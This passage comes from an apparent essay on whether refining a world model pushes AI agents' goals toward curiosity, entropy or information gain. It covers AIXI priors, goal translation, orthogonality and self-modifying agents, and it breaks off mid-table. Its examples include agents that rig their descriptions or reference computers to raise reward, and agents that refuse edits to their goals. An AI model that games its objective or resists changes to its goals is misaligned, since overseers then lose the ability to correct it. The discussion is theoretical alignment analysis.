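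Even a goal defined over an agent's inputs keeps its meaning only while the inputs stay the same kind of thing. De Blanc assumes that an agent's sensors and motors are fixed, and leaves open what to do when somebody replaces them. Suppose an agent wants as little surprise as possible from a camera that sends a million black or white pixels, and an engineer offers it one with eight million. The original goal doesn't determine how the agent should score the new camera. If it adds up the surprise from every pixel, it has a reason to refuse the new camera, and would do better still with a camera of one pixel. If it counts only the old pixels, its goal refers to a device that will soon be thrown away. If it averages the surprise per pixel, it can halve its score by adding a million pixels that are always black to the original million.

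### Entropy depends on the grouping

Entropy depends on what counts as a separate outcome. A fair die has an entropy of 1 bit if an agent distinguishes only odd from even, and 2.58 bits if it distinguishes the six faces. If the agent also distinguishes the four directions the die can face with the same side up, there are 24 outcomes and the entropy is 4.58 bits.

Suppose the agent wants as much entropy as possible and can either roll the die or spin a wheel with three equal sectors.

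| What the agent distinguishes | Die | Wheel | The agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even; sector | 1.00 bits | 1.58 bits | Wheel |
| Face; sector | 2.58 | 1.58 | Die |
| Full orientation; sector | 4.58 | 1.58 | Die |
| Face and heading to the nearest degree; wheel's angle to a hundredth of a degree | 11.08 | 15.14 | Wheel |

The last row assumes that all angles are equally likely. The die and the wheel are the same in every row, and the agent applies the same formula correctly each time. Its preference changes only because it describes the outcomes differently.

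The same issue arises in thermodynamics. In *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, the physicist Jaynes (1965) gives the example of a crystal of Rochelle salt, whose entropy depends on temperature and pressure in one set of experiments and on temperature, strain and electric polarization in another. He calls it meaningless to ask for the crystal's entropy until someone specifies which variables define its state. The mathematician Grad (1961) likewise held that the choice of entropy depends on a person's interests, the precision available and the method of description. He suspected that the belief in a single entropy was "possibly theological in origin".

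A discovery can change the description used to calculate entropy. Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, imagines that argon comes in two kinds that nobody can yet tell apart, only one of which dissolves in an undiscovered element, Whifnium. Today, a physicist who opens a valve between two tanks of argon at the same temperature and pressure says that the entropy stays the same. If each tank held a different kind, in equal amounts, a physicist who knew about Whifnium would say that the entropy rose by one bit per atom, even if every atom followed the same path in both accounts. The difference matters in practice because the second physicist could have used Whifnium to get work out of the mixing, up to about 1,700 joules for 40 grams of argon at room temperature.

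Entropy in this sense isn't a matter of opinion because, Jaynes says, once experimenters choose their variables and stick to them, the entropy they measure obeys the second law. But an agent that wanted to increase entropy would be indifferent to opening the valve until the discovery, and would then want to open it.

An agent might try to avoid choosing a grouping by distinguishing every particle's position and velocity, but in classical mechanics the entropy of that description never changes in an isolated system. Jaynes noted in a 1965 paper that physicists who wanted it to rise had grouped neighboring states together, and that the increase comes only from the grouping. The agent therefore could not raise the total entropy without choosing how to group states.

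### Kolmogorov complexity depends on the computer

Kolmogorov complexity needs no grouping, but it does need a computer to run the programs. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice matters. For any two universal computers *U* and *V*, there is a constant *c* such that

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

for every string *x*. The constant is roughly the length of the longer of two translation programs, one that lets *U* run programs written for *V* and one that does the reverse. If one string is more complex than another by over 2*c* bits on one computer, it is also more complex on the other. Large enough differences therefore survive a change of computer.

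The constant can be very large, though. For example, a computer could print a fixed random string of a million bits whenever a program starts with 1, and run the rest of the program as an ordinary computer would whenever it starts with 0. This computer is universal, and it raises the complexity of any other string by at most one bit, but it lowers the random string's complexity from about a million bits to one. An agent rewarded for compression progress and free to redesign its reference computer could build its whole history into one instruction and collect nearly the full length of that history as reward without learning anything.

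The theorem also covers only optimal machines, those that can run any other machine's programs with a fixed number of extra bits. *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (2020) explains that without optimality, the difference between two machines' complexity values has no constant bound. Real agents' compressors are not optimal. For example, when compressing the digits of π, the gap in compressed length between a compressor that only counts frequencies and one that finds the short program for π grows by about 3.3 bits with every digit.

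### How a bad reference computer ruins a universal agent

The choice of computer has a limited effect on prediction. Solomonoff's method predicts by giving shorter programs more weight. On a computable sequence, its number of errors is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity, and switching computers raises that limit by at most a fixed number. In a 2003 paper, Hutter extended the method from predicting to acting and described the result, AIXI, as a theory "without adjustable parameters".

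Twelve years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the reference computer is such a parameter by proving that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI. One of the paper's reference computers scrambles the agent's actions with a random key as long as the agent's life. The agent then believes that its actions make no difference, so all its options look equally good.

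Another computer makes AIXI obey any rule of conduct that a program can compute. It gives a high weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule but gives zero reward forever once the agent breaks it. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 that it is in the punishing world. Its expected reward for breaking the rule is then less than 0.001, even if breaking it in the alternative world might give the maximum reward. The agent will keep obeying as long as it expects more than 0.001 from doing so. It never corrects its belief, because the punishing world looks exactly like a normal one to an agent that obeys.

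If the rule is to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the others wrong, AIXI earns a third of the available reward, while random guessing would earn half. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem because a threat about the future can't deter it.

A change of reference computer that hardly affects how well an agent compresses its data can determine everything the agent does, so a small invariance constant doesn't show that the agent will behave similarly on both computers. In Leike and Hutter's construction, the dogmatic computer can run the ordinary one's programs with about 10 extra bits if the threshold is 0.001. Translating in the other direction takes little more than a description of the rule and the ordinary computer, which can be short for a rule such as "do nothing".

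The result also affects what it means to call an optimizer powerful. Shane Legg and Hutter formally define an agent's intelligence as the reward it would earn across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting more. Simplicity depends on the computer used to measure it, so the score does too. Leike and Hutter show that, for any chosen margin, there is a computer on which doing nothing scores within that margin of the maximum. They also show that there is a computer on which AIXI scores close to zero while other agents score close to 1. Anyone claiming that all sufficiently intelligent agents converge on some value would therefore have to specify which computer is used to measure their intelligence.

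Leike and Hutter think these computers should count as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Defining it as a computer with short translations to and from a reference computer leaves open which reference computer to choose. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to weight computers by having them emulate one another at random, so that those that are hard to emulate would get little weight. He proved that the process never settles into stable weights, and suggests that every other way of removing the constants must fail too.

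More exploration partly solves the problem. BayesExp, an agent that explores in bursts, eventually does as well on average as an agent that knows the environment, whichever reference computer is used. But Leike and Hutter note that it has to take exploratory actions that it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by walking into a trap, because every action is optimal where nothing it does matters.

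### What survives relabelling

Renaming the outcomes of a die roll doesn't change its entropy, but changing the coordinates of a continuous variable can. Ellerman (2020), in *Extending Shannon entropy to continuous variables*, quotes Claude Shannon as saying that entropy is absolute for discrete outcomes but "relative to the coordinate system" for continuous ones. The entropy of a continuous variable can also be negative.

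Suppose one machine cuts square tiles with sides between 1 and 2 centimeters, and another cuts tiles with sides between 3 and 3.9 centimeters, with every length in each range equally likely. Measured by side, the differential entropies are 0 and −0.15 bits, so an agent that maximizes entropy prefers the first machine. Measured by area, they are 1.56 and 2.63 bits, so it prefers the second. The preference reverses even though the two descriptions contain the same information, since a tile's side determines its area.

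Kullback–Leibler divergence does not have this problem. If *y* is a smooth one-to-one function of *x*, changing from *x* to *y* divides every probability density by the same factor, the slope of the function at that point. The divergence contains only ratios of the two densities, so the factor cancels:

$$\frac{p_Y(y)}{q_Y(y)} = \frac{p_X(x)/|dy/dx|}{q_X(x)/|dy/dx|} = \frac{p_X(x)}{q_X(x)}$$

Mutual information, the average amount of information that one variable gives about another, is also a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it too stays the same when the variables are merely renamed or rescaled. Learning that a tile from the first machine has a side longer than 1.5 centimeters provides 1 bit whether the agent thinks in sides or areas. The same holds for expected information gain, which is the mutual information between hypotheses and observations, and for empowerment, which is the largest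 possible mutual information between actions and sensor readings.

A better world model usually separates things the old model lumped together, or drops a distinction, instead of just renaming things. Some of these changes also leave divergence unaffected. If somebody tells an agent that a die has landed on an odd number, the agent gains 1 bit whether it distinguishes two outcomes, six faces or 24 orientations. Adding detail doesn't change the gain as long as the observation gives no extra information about that detail.

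But finer distinctions also create new things to learn. Suppose the agent can ask for one of two hints about the die: whether the number is odd or even, or which pair it is in (1–2, 3–4 or 5–6). An agent that distinguishes only odd from even gains 1 bit from the first hint and nothing from the second, because each pair contains one odd and one even number. An agent that distinguishes all six faces gains 1 bit from the first and 1.58 from the second. The finer model reverses the agent's preference between the hints, even though relabelling the outcomes would not change the information gain.

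### Information gain, free energy and empowerment

Information gain also depends on the agent's hypotheses and the probability it assigns to each. For idealized knowledge-seeking agents, the reference computer supplies these probabilities (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*). A bad choice of computer harms such an agent less than it harms AIXI, since the agent eventually learns its environment perfectly. But the choice still affects how much the agent expects to learn from each experiment, and so which experiments it prefers.

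Two theories can make identical predictions and still imply different amounts of information gain. An agent certain that a coin is fair and its tosses random learns nothing from them. Suppose it then adopts a theory in which unknown details fix every result in advance, and it considers all possible sequences of results equally likely. Both theories give heads a probability of one half on every toss, whatever has happened before. Under the new theory, each toss rules out half of the remaining sequences, so the agent gains 1 bit. Its surprise is the same under both theories, but all of it now counts as information instead of noise. If an agent that seeks information gain made the same change to its theory of television static, it would start watching static it had learned to ignore.

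The reverse can happen too. An agent that attributes radioactive decay to a hidden mechanism can learn about the mechanism from every click of a Geiger counter. If it accepts the standard quantum theory, in which the timing is random, the clicks have no value to it once it knows the decay rate. The agent could value only knowledge of lasting laws, which would make the coin dull under either theory. But it would then need a rule for telling laws from particular facts, and a change of theory may change what counts as a law.

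Free energy has both kinds of dependence. Its divergence term doesn't depend on units, but its surprise term does if observations are continuous. Switching a thermometer from Celsius to Fahrenheit adds about 0.59 nats to the surprise of every reading. This doesn't change the agent's choices, because it adds the same amount to every option. A scale that stretches some readings more than others can change them, as in the tile example. The surprise of an observation also changes when the agent's model gives it a different probability. Expected free energy includes information gain, so an agent that minimizes it could make a different choice about the coin even if its predictions and preferences stayed the same.

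Empowerment holds up best when only the agent's theory changes. The probabilities that connect its actions to its sensor readings are facts about its situation, and a better theory only lets the agent estimate them more accurately. Empowerment is much less robust to changes in the agent's body. On Klyubin and colleagues' grid, an agent looking two steps ahead moves out of a corner because it can reach more cells in the open. If it added a sensor that records its last two moves, each of its 25 possible sequences would produce a different reading. Its empowerment would then be 4.64 bits everywhere, even in a locked cell, and it would no longer have a reason to leave the corner.

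### The same formula with a different target

An agent can keep maximizing "entropy" or "information gain" through every change in its world model while the outcomes it pursues change completely, just as someone who always orders the dish of the day can follow that rule in any restaurant but will eat something different in each. The argument from changing world models shows at most that the formula survives. To support a claim about what advanced agents will do, it would also have to show that the outcomes they pursue stay the same.

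An agent that wanted to maximize the entropy of whether a die roll is odd or even could keep that original target after it learned about the die's faces. But this goal is as specific as a goal about paperclips. If the agent's new model of physics didn't contain dice, it would have to work out what now counts as an odd roll, and could use a translation method like de Blanc's. A goal about paperclips would be no harder to translate in principle.

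Alternatively, it could apply the formula to whatever description it currently uses. It would then never need a translation, but it would have a reason to choose descriptions that raise its score. An agent that wanted entropy could describe the die's heading to a millionth of a degree and gain about 20 bits per roll compared with measuring to the nearest degree, without changing the die. An agent that wanted low surprise could switch to a description with a single outcome, which is always certain. A designer could try to prevent this by requiring the agent to use its most accurate model, but accuracy alone doesn't single out one description. The two theories of the coin predict equally well, and a description of the die by its faces is no less accurate for leaving out the heading.

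Goals outside information theory can use this kind of formula too. Hibbard's descriptions would let an agent pursue "whatever in my current model best matches these pictures of paperclips" under any theory that had a best match.

Two agents can also use the same formula and have different goals. Suppose both want as much entropy as possible from the next throw, but one distinguishes only odd from even and the other distinguishes the faces. If they have time for only one throw, the first will want to spin the wheel and the second will want to roll the die.

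## Whether refining a world model pushes other goals toward these values

An agent that wants high entropy can keep applying its formula after its world model changes, even if it then pursues different outcomes. This seems harder for an agent that wants paperclips, because its new model may not define them. According to this argument, an agent has to want something to act, so it will end up wanting something that is still defined.

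The argument is strongest if world models change many times, because even a slight risk at each change would eventually remove almost every ordinary goal. If each change has a 5% chance of making a given goal meaningless, the goal has a 36% chance of surviving 20 changes and less than a 1% chance of surviving 100.

### De Blanc's translation method

The argument fails if an agent can translate its goal into its new world model. In De Blanc's proposal, the agent keeps its old utility function *U* and looks for a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's. The utility of a new state *s* is then *U*(φ(*s*)). If φ gives only probabilities for the matching old states, the agent averages their utilities, weighted by probability.

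His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action *x*, a model has a table *T*<sup>x</sup> that gives the probability of moving from one state to another. It also has a table *A* that gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

De Blanc reasons that two good models of the same reality should resemble each other. If they differ only in their labels, φ should simply match the labels, and if they are nearly the same, φ should come close to doing so. He also looks for a map φ<sup>−1</sup> in the other direction, which need not be an exact inverse. The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the answer back without losing much accuracy. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should predict similar sensor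 readings. The agent therefore chooses the maps that minimize

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\varphi^{-1}T_0^x\varphi) + D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\varphi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\varphi\, T_1^x\varphi^{-1}) + D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\varphi^{-1})$$

where *D* adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences for all the states. (The paper's printed formula has an extra factor in each sensor term, which doesn't fit the sizes of the tables and looks like a slip.)

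De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. A program that started from random maps and kept making small improvements settled on several different answers. The best of ten runs gave this map:

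| Place in the new model | Matching place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The agent gave place 4 in its old model a utility of 1 and the others 0, so it now gives place 5 a utility of 1 and the others 0. It still walks to the right end.

Other goals would carry over less cleanly. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four places, which is third from the left and second from the right. Under the same map, place 4 is worth 1 and place 3 is worth about 0.5, so the agent would go to place 4. It would treat its goal as "second from the right", although nothing in the original goal favors that reading over "third from the left".

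The map also gives poor predictions. In the new model, a step to the right from the middle of the corridor always leads to place 4. If the agent used the map to predict that step, it would expect to reach place 4 only 36% of the time and the right end about half the time. These errors do no harm as long as the agent predicts with the new model and uses the old one only to judge the results.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It takes too much computation for large models, and he leaves open how to handle continuous models or models with time steps of different lengths. A program that stopped at a worse answer could give the agent a different goal. The method picks the best map it can find but doesn't detect when even that map is bad.

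Still, the corridor example shows that a goal can stay defined under a new model. De Blanc also suggests that programmers could specify a goal in one model and have it translated into a whole family of models before switching the agent on. The agent would then face no crisis when moving between models in that family. An agent that foresaw a change of model would have its own reason to prepare a translation, to protect its goal.

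Real changes of theory are messier than adding a place to a corridor, but a better theory usually has to explain why the old one worked. Quantum physics has its own definition of temperature, and people who accept it still heat their houses. Goals are harder to translate when they rely on something the old theory got wrong. Suppose an agent wants two lamps 1,000 kilometers apart to flash at the same moment, and then learns relativity. If the flashes are simultaneous for someone standing beside a lamp, they are about a third of a millisecond apart for a traveler moving from one lamp toward the other at a tenth of the speed of light. The agent has to decide whose clock to use, but it can still care about the lamps.

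### When no translation fits

Some goals are about things that turn out not to exist. Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston. Suppose an agent wants to own as much phlogiston as possible and then learns that combustion is a reaction with oxygen. It could reinterpret its goal as owning fuel, which the old theory considered rich in phlogiston, or hydrogen, which some chemists thought was phlogiston itself, but neither is a good match.

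| Response | What the agent does next | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model for judging outcomes | Hoards charcoal and anything else the old theory considered rich in phlogiston | The old model may give no verdict on new situations |
| Spread value over several translations | Hoards hydrogen, which counts under both | Somebody has to choose the weights |
| Become indifferent | Nothing in particular, because all outcomes are equally good | The agent stops being an optimizer |
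| Adopt a new goal | Depends on the goal | Something other than the lost goal has to choose it |

In the second row, suppose the agent gives fuel a weight of 0.6 and hydrogen a weight of 0.4. It then values a metric ton of charcoal at 0.6 and a metric ton of hydrogen at 1, because hydrogen is also a fuel.

None of these responses leads to curiosity. An agent that keeps its old model or spreads its value is still pursuing something like its old goal. An agent also doesn't have to want anything, since a utility function that gives every outcome the same value can be stated in any model, just as a goal about surprise can. An agent with several goals may also lose one and keep pursuing the rest.

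If the agent adopts a new goal, something must determine which one. This might be its remaining goals or a fallback its designers specified, which could be anything. Requiring the new goal to survive every change of theory hardly narrows the choice. For example, an agent that will receive ten more yes-or-no inputs could receive any of 1,024 sequences. There are about 10<sup>308</sup> ways to divide these into wanted and unwanted sequences, and each division is a goal that stays meaningful under any new physics, as long as the sensors stay the same.

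An agent that is unsure how to translate its goal has a reason to learn more, but it is curious only as a means, and only until it settles on a translation. Learning may not help, since no experiment can establish whether "phlogiston" should now mean fuel or hydrogen.

### A preference for simple goals

Some people have extended Schmidhuber's theory of compression to all minds. They suggest that an efficient mind would simplify its goals as it simplifies its beliefs, so all such minds would drift toward values with short descriptions.

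This argument is most plausible for goals that reuse parts the agent already has. A predictive agent already calculates its own surprise, so a goal of keeping surprise low needs only a pointer to that number, while a goal about paperclips needs a description of paperclips. But a goal of keeping surprise high needs the same pointer and is practically as short, even though the first goal leads the agent to a dark room and the second to a noisy television. Simplicity therefore doesn't favor either goal over the other, and indifference to surprise is simpler than both.

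Schmidhuber's theory doesn't imply a preference for simple goals. Under the theory, an agent gets reward for shortening its record of what it has observed, and an agent with a long, complicated goal could do that equally well. An agent that protects its goal would also compress it only in ways that preserved its meaning, as zipping a document preserves every word. A training process that favored simple goals could still affect which goals an agent forms, but that effect wouldn't come from refining a world model.

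### Reflection

Land, the philosopher who influenced e/acc, thinks that an intelligent agent will examine its goals and outgrow the arbitrary ones. Jessica Taylor, a former AI alignment researcher, discusses his case in *book review xenosystems*, a review of his collected blog posts. Land holds that the drives Omohundro described, such as acquiring resources, are the only real purposes. He writes that "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value". He cites evolution's failure to make humans want to maximize their genes as evidence that a mind won't stay bound to a fixed goal.

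But people never had spreading their genes as a goal. The example shows that a selection process can produce minds that don't aim at what it selects for, which is different from a mind abandoning a goal it already has. Taylor notes that Yudkowsky uses the same example to argue that aligning an AI is difficult.

Land's main argument reworks a thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land says that Gandhi must either trust intelligence above everything else or refuse to think, and that refusing to think is self-defeating because one can't use reason to justify distrusting reason.

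But Gandhi could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out which changes to his values he would accept. He can also refuse the pill without distrusting reason. Suppose an AI that wants titanium cubes is offered a pill that would double the number it can make. If there is a 60% chance that the pill would replace its goal, it can expect 80% as many cubes as it would make without the pill, and should refuse. If the chance is 30%, it can expect 140% as many and should accept. In both cases the AI reasons without difficulty and chooses according to its goal.

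Taylor accepts part of Land's case. She argues that human values apply to the universe as it really is only after people have thought them through, so it makes little sense to treat thinking as only a tool for serving values that are already complete. She asks which arrangement of stars a rabbit would prefer. No translation of the rabbit's preferences could answer this, because they never extended that far. She still sees no good reason to doubt that an optimizer with a fixed goal, such as a paperclip maximizer, is possible in theory, but she is much less sure that anyone could build one.

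Taylor also rejects Bostrom's picture of intelligence and goals as two independent axes. Suppose an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap it likes. It can pay for three swaps and end up with the fruit it started with. Avoiding every such cycle in a complicated world takes a lot of computation, so more intelligent agents should have more consistent preferences. This counts against the strong form of orthogonality in Arbital, which holds that a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of computing it. But even perfectly consistent preferences can be about almost anything, so she doesn't expect all goals to converge. She suggests that the angle between the axes is somewhere between 0 and 90 degrees, if the metaphor is still useful.

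Taylor calls this middle position the obliqueness thesis. As *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* summarizes it, agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay separate from them. Beliefs and values can be hard to tell apart. An agent that thinks rain and sunshine equally likely, but cares twice as much about what happens when it rains, makes the same choices as one that cares equally about both but gives rain a probability of two thirds. Ordinary evidence won't make their choices differ, because a forecast that doubles the odds of rain for one also doubles them for the other.

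If Taylor is right, becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's goals, which undermines the strong forms of orthogonality. But making preferences consistent doesn't push them toward information gain or low surprise in particular. An agent that wants paperclips would still want paperclips after making its preferences consistent.

### Selection among competing agents

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* goes further than Taylor and follows Land. Its most specific argument is that an agent with a goal like making paperclips has to keep translating between physics and an everyday idea of bent wire, through every change of world model, while defending itself against rivals that pursue capability directly. The essay suggests that in a ruthless race, the extra work of translating may be enough to make the agent lose.

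How much this matters depends on the size of the cost. A self-copying machine that weighs one kilogram would need about 100 doublings to reach the mass of the Sun. Suppose a rival with a running cost grows more slowly:

| Reduction in growth rate | Size of the slower machine when the faster one reaches the Sun's mass |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% of the faster one's |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.1% |

The first handicap would hardly matter, but the last would probably be fatal. A paperclip maximizer that puts off making paperclips also puts off most of the translating, so it should be near the top of the table. The essay accepts that such an agent could pursue science and computing power "for now", but doubts that its goal would hold up under reflection and unforeseen changes. It does not estimate how large the handicap would be.

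Taylor's review gives a strong reason to expect that having other goals would be only a small disadvantage. She argues that an AI devoted to human welfare and a paperclip maximizer would agree for perhaps millions of years on what to do, such as harvesting the Sun's energy and sending probes across the galaxy. If so, competition during that time would favor agents that seek knowledge and resources, largely regardless of their final goals.

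Selection could also end early. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls it the real crux that an agent with a crude goal might need to win only once. It replies that the winner would still have to repair itself, control its own copies and watch for new threats, all of which take intelligence. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* expects a sole surviving AI to break up into competing ones, which would restart selection. Neither reply shows that the winner would give up its goal, since it could pursue security as a means to that goal. Taylor also points out a tension in Land's theory. Land thinks a government can learn to anticipate what competition would otherwise punish, but if one learned this well enough, breaking away from it would bring no advantage and selection might stop.

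Even continued competition might not favor intelligence. A commenter on the essay points to ants, which succeed by being well adapted to their surroundings, and suggests that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs could outcompete very clever ones. The essay's writer replies that ants don't compete with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. This is a fair answer about ants, but programs that reproduce with very few resources and copy each other's methods would adapt much faster than ants.

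The essay's evidence that goals shift in a particular direction comes from humans. A drive to explore the next valley has become a drive to map the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and a desire for status has led to category theory and rockets. These examples show old drives taking new forms as intelligence grows. They are weaker evidence of convergence, because the old forms also persist, as in the essay's own mentions of flirting and Las Vegas.

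Some people hope that competition among AIs would also produce values that humans recognize, such as friendship, play and curiosity, because competition produced them in humans. Critics reply that AIs could copy themselves or merge instead of making friends, and that a good enough planner could work out when to cooperate or explore without caring about either. On this view, competition favors caring about such things for their own sake only when agents can't reliably work out when these things are useful, or when other agents can read their motives and prefer to deal with agents that really care. The second condition could hold even among superintelligences, but competition would then favor whatever motives the other agents wanted to see.

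*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* gives examples of evidence that would count against its argument, such as AI models that keep their literal training targets through large changes in their world models, and agents with narrow goals that regularly beat agents pursuing intelligence in complex environments. This makes selection the most testable of the four routes. It is also the best supported, because it explains why a surviving population would tend to seek knowledge and resources. That support covers how most survivors would behave, but whether they would want knowledge for its own sake depends on how much other goals would disadvantage them, which has not been measured. The essay also allows for the possibility of a brilliant paperclip maximizer.

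## Whether knowledge sought as a means becomes an end

A highly intelligent paperclip maximizer would have to learn a great deal about mining, metallurgy and its rivals. People who spend their lives learning often come to value it for its own sake, but the maximizer need not, because an agent can calculate how useful a piece of knowledge would be.

### What information is worth without curiosity

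Information is worth however much it improves the result an agent can expect. Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips and can work one of two mines. The old mine will certainly yield enough metal for 50 tons of clips. The new one has a 0.4 probability of containing rich ore, which would yield 100 tons, and otherwise will yield nothing. Its expected yield is therefore 40 tons, so without further information the agent will choose the old mine.

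The agent can also drill a test hole, which gives the right answer nine times in ten. There is a 42% chance of a good result, which would raise the probability of rich ore to about 0.86 and make the new mine the better choice. After a bad result, the agent would stay with the old mine. On average it would end up with

$$0.42 \times 85.7 + 0.58 \times 50 = 65$$

tons, so the test is worth 15 tons, and the agent should pay any price below that.

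If the old mine yielded 90 tons, the same test would be worthless, because even after a good result the new mine's expected yield would be only 86 tons. The test would still provide about half a bit of information, so an agent that valued information gain for its own sake would still want it.

It is harder to estimate the value of information when nobody can say in advance what it might be useful for. Someone who digs up an odd patch of ground out of curiosity may find buried treasure that no plan would have led them to. If Anyone Builds It replies that an agent can learn from experience how often such investigations turn up something valuable. If one odd patch in 200 hides something worth 1,000 clips, a look is worth 5 clips on average, and an agent with no curiosity should look whenever doing so would use up fewer than 5 clips. The site adds that human curiosity is a poor guide to what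 is worth knowing. People long found an angry Thor a satisfying explanation of lightning, while the much more useful physics that replaced it bores many students.

### Curious behavior and the wish to know

In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* (2023), Nate Soares, who wrote that site with Yudkowsky, distinguishes three senses of "curiosity": something people enjoy and value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them, and the behavior that the drive produces, such as noticing a surprise and pursuing it until it makes sense. Soares argues that a capable AI needs the behavior, but that this doesn't show it will have the drive, let alone value discovery as an end. He compares this with survival, which an AI can pursue for the sake of its other goals without fearing death.

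If Anyone Builds It illustrates the difference with a superintelligence that has a billion galaxies and wants to eat as much cheesecake as possible, the tastier the better. It can't calculate in advance which recipe is best, so it might spend a million years and all the resources of one galaxy trying every plausible recipe, never the same one twice. The search would use a billionth of its resources, so making the cheesecake even 1% better would be worth ten million times what the search used. During those million years the superintelligence would seem devoted to novelty. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time, without trying anything new again.

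The site compares such an agent deciding to make itself curious to a person taking a drug that makes them feel delighted whenever they open a car door. The drug wouldn't make them better at buying groceries, and they might end up opening and closing the door without getting in. Even an AI that wanted to feel good would have little reason to make the feeling depend on discoveries, since it could arrange to feel good all the time.

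### When an agent protects its goals

This argument assumes that an agent judges a change to its goals by the goals it has now. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows how much depends on that assumption. It defines three kinds of agent that can rewrite their own utility functions at any time. Suppose an agent wants titanium cubes and expects to make 100. If it rewrote itself to value discovery, it would spend most of its time on research and make 10.

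| Kind of agent | Judges the future by | Takes into account that the edit will change its later actions | Response to the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Its present goal | Yes | Refuses, because it expects 10 cubes instead of 100 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | No | Indifferent, because it expects 100 cubes either way |
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have by then | Makes no difference to the result | Accepts if it expects to do better by the new goal |

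Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will change itself only in ways that serve its original goal equally well. An ignorant agent might make itself curious by accident, but it might as easily turn itself into anything else. A hedonistic agent wants to change its goal, but its best choice is a goal that every possible situation satisfies completely, so it would have no reason to choose curiosity, which it could satisfy only by finding things out.

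The theorem covers only changes that the agent makes to itself, and it assumes that the agent knows what each change will do. An agent that often misjudged its own edits could drift away from its goal. The theorem also applies to agents that are already curious. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that an AI that began with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth. That is plausible if the AI regards the drive as a tool. But an AI that values discovery for its own sake will refuse, for the same reason that the cube maximizer refuses to become curious.

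Realistic agents may even become less inclined to explore. Designers often make an agent occasionally try a random action so that it doesn't settle on false beliefs about the world. Everitt and colleagues point out that these actions usually look wasteful to the agent, which may therefore rewrite itself to stop exploring.

### How animals and people came to want knowledge

Soares and Yudkowsky concede that training may turn useful strategies into final goals. They suggest that an AI rewarded for random exploration early in its training might develop its own instincts about what to investigate, but they expect these instincts to look unlike human curiosity.

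There is good evidence that animals evolved to value exploration for its own sake. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys will press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) reviews the research and concludes that evolution built this motive in. On this account, individual animals do not start out exploring as a means and later come to value it as an end. An older theory held that animals learn to like exploring because it has led to food or safety. If that were true, exploring should lose its appeal once it stopped leading to either, as a bell stops making a dog salivate if food never follows it. But exploring keeps its appeal, and children explore so soon after birth that they have had little chance to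 learn that it leads to either.

The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* that a means can become an end within a single life, because adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then stop depending on them. A man who goes to sea to earn a living later becomes a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. A student who chooses a course because it meets at a convenient hour ends up absorbed in the subject for life.

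Another psychologist, William McDougall, objected that if practice turned means into ends, people should have an ever stronger urge to walk and get dressed. Allport replied that a skill supplies its own motive only while it is imperfect. A learner is eager to master driving, but once they can drive, they do it to get somewhere. A scientist's interest can last a lifetime because the problems are never completely solved.

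On this account, knowledge is unusually likely to become an end, because nobody finishes acquiring it. However, most of Allport's evidence is anecdotal, and his animal experiments mainly show that habits persist. In one, rats kept using a long path to their goal for a time after they had learned a short one. Allport also wanted to explain why people's motives differ so much, so his theory predicts variety, with the same process making one person a scholar and another a miser. He even thought that curiosity might be acquired, but evidence from young children counts against this.

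### When a reward for novelty helps

Singh and colleagues also tested which motives evolution should be expected to build in. They distinguished an agent's fitness, which in their experiments was the amount of food it ate in its lifetime, from its reward, the signal it learned from. They then searched for the reward that led to the highest fitness.

In one experiment, a simulated bird lived on a 3×3 grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm was always at the end of one corridor, but the bird could detect it only when it was on the same square. Whenever the bird ate, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird was rewarded for eating and for doing something it hadn't done recently in that place.

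| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (the bird moves at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
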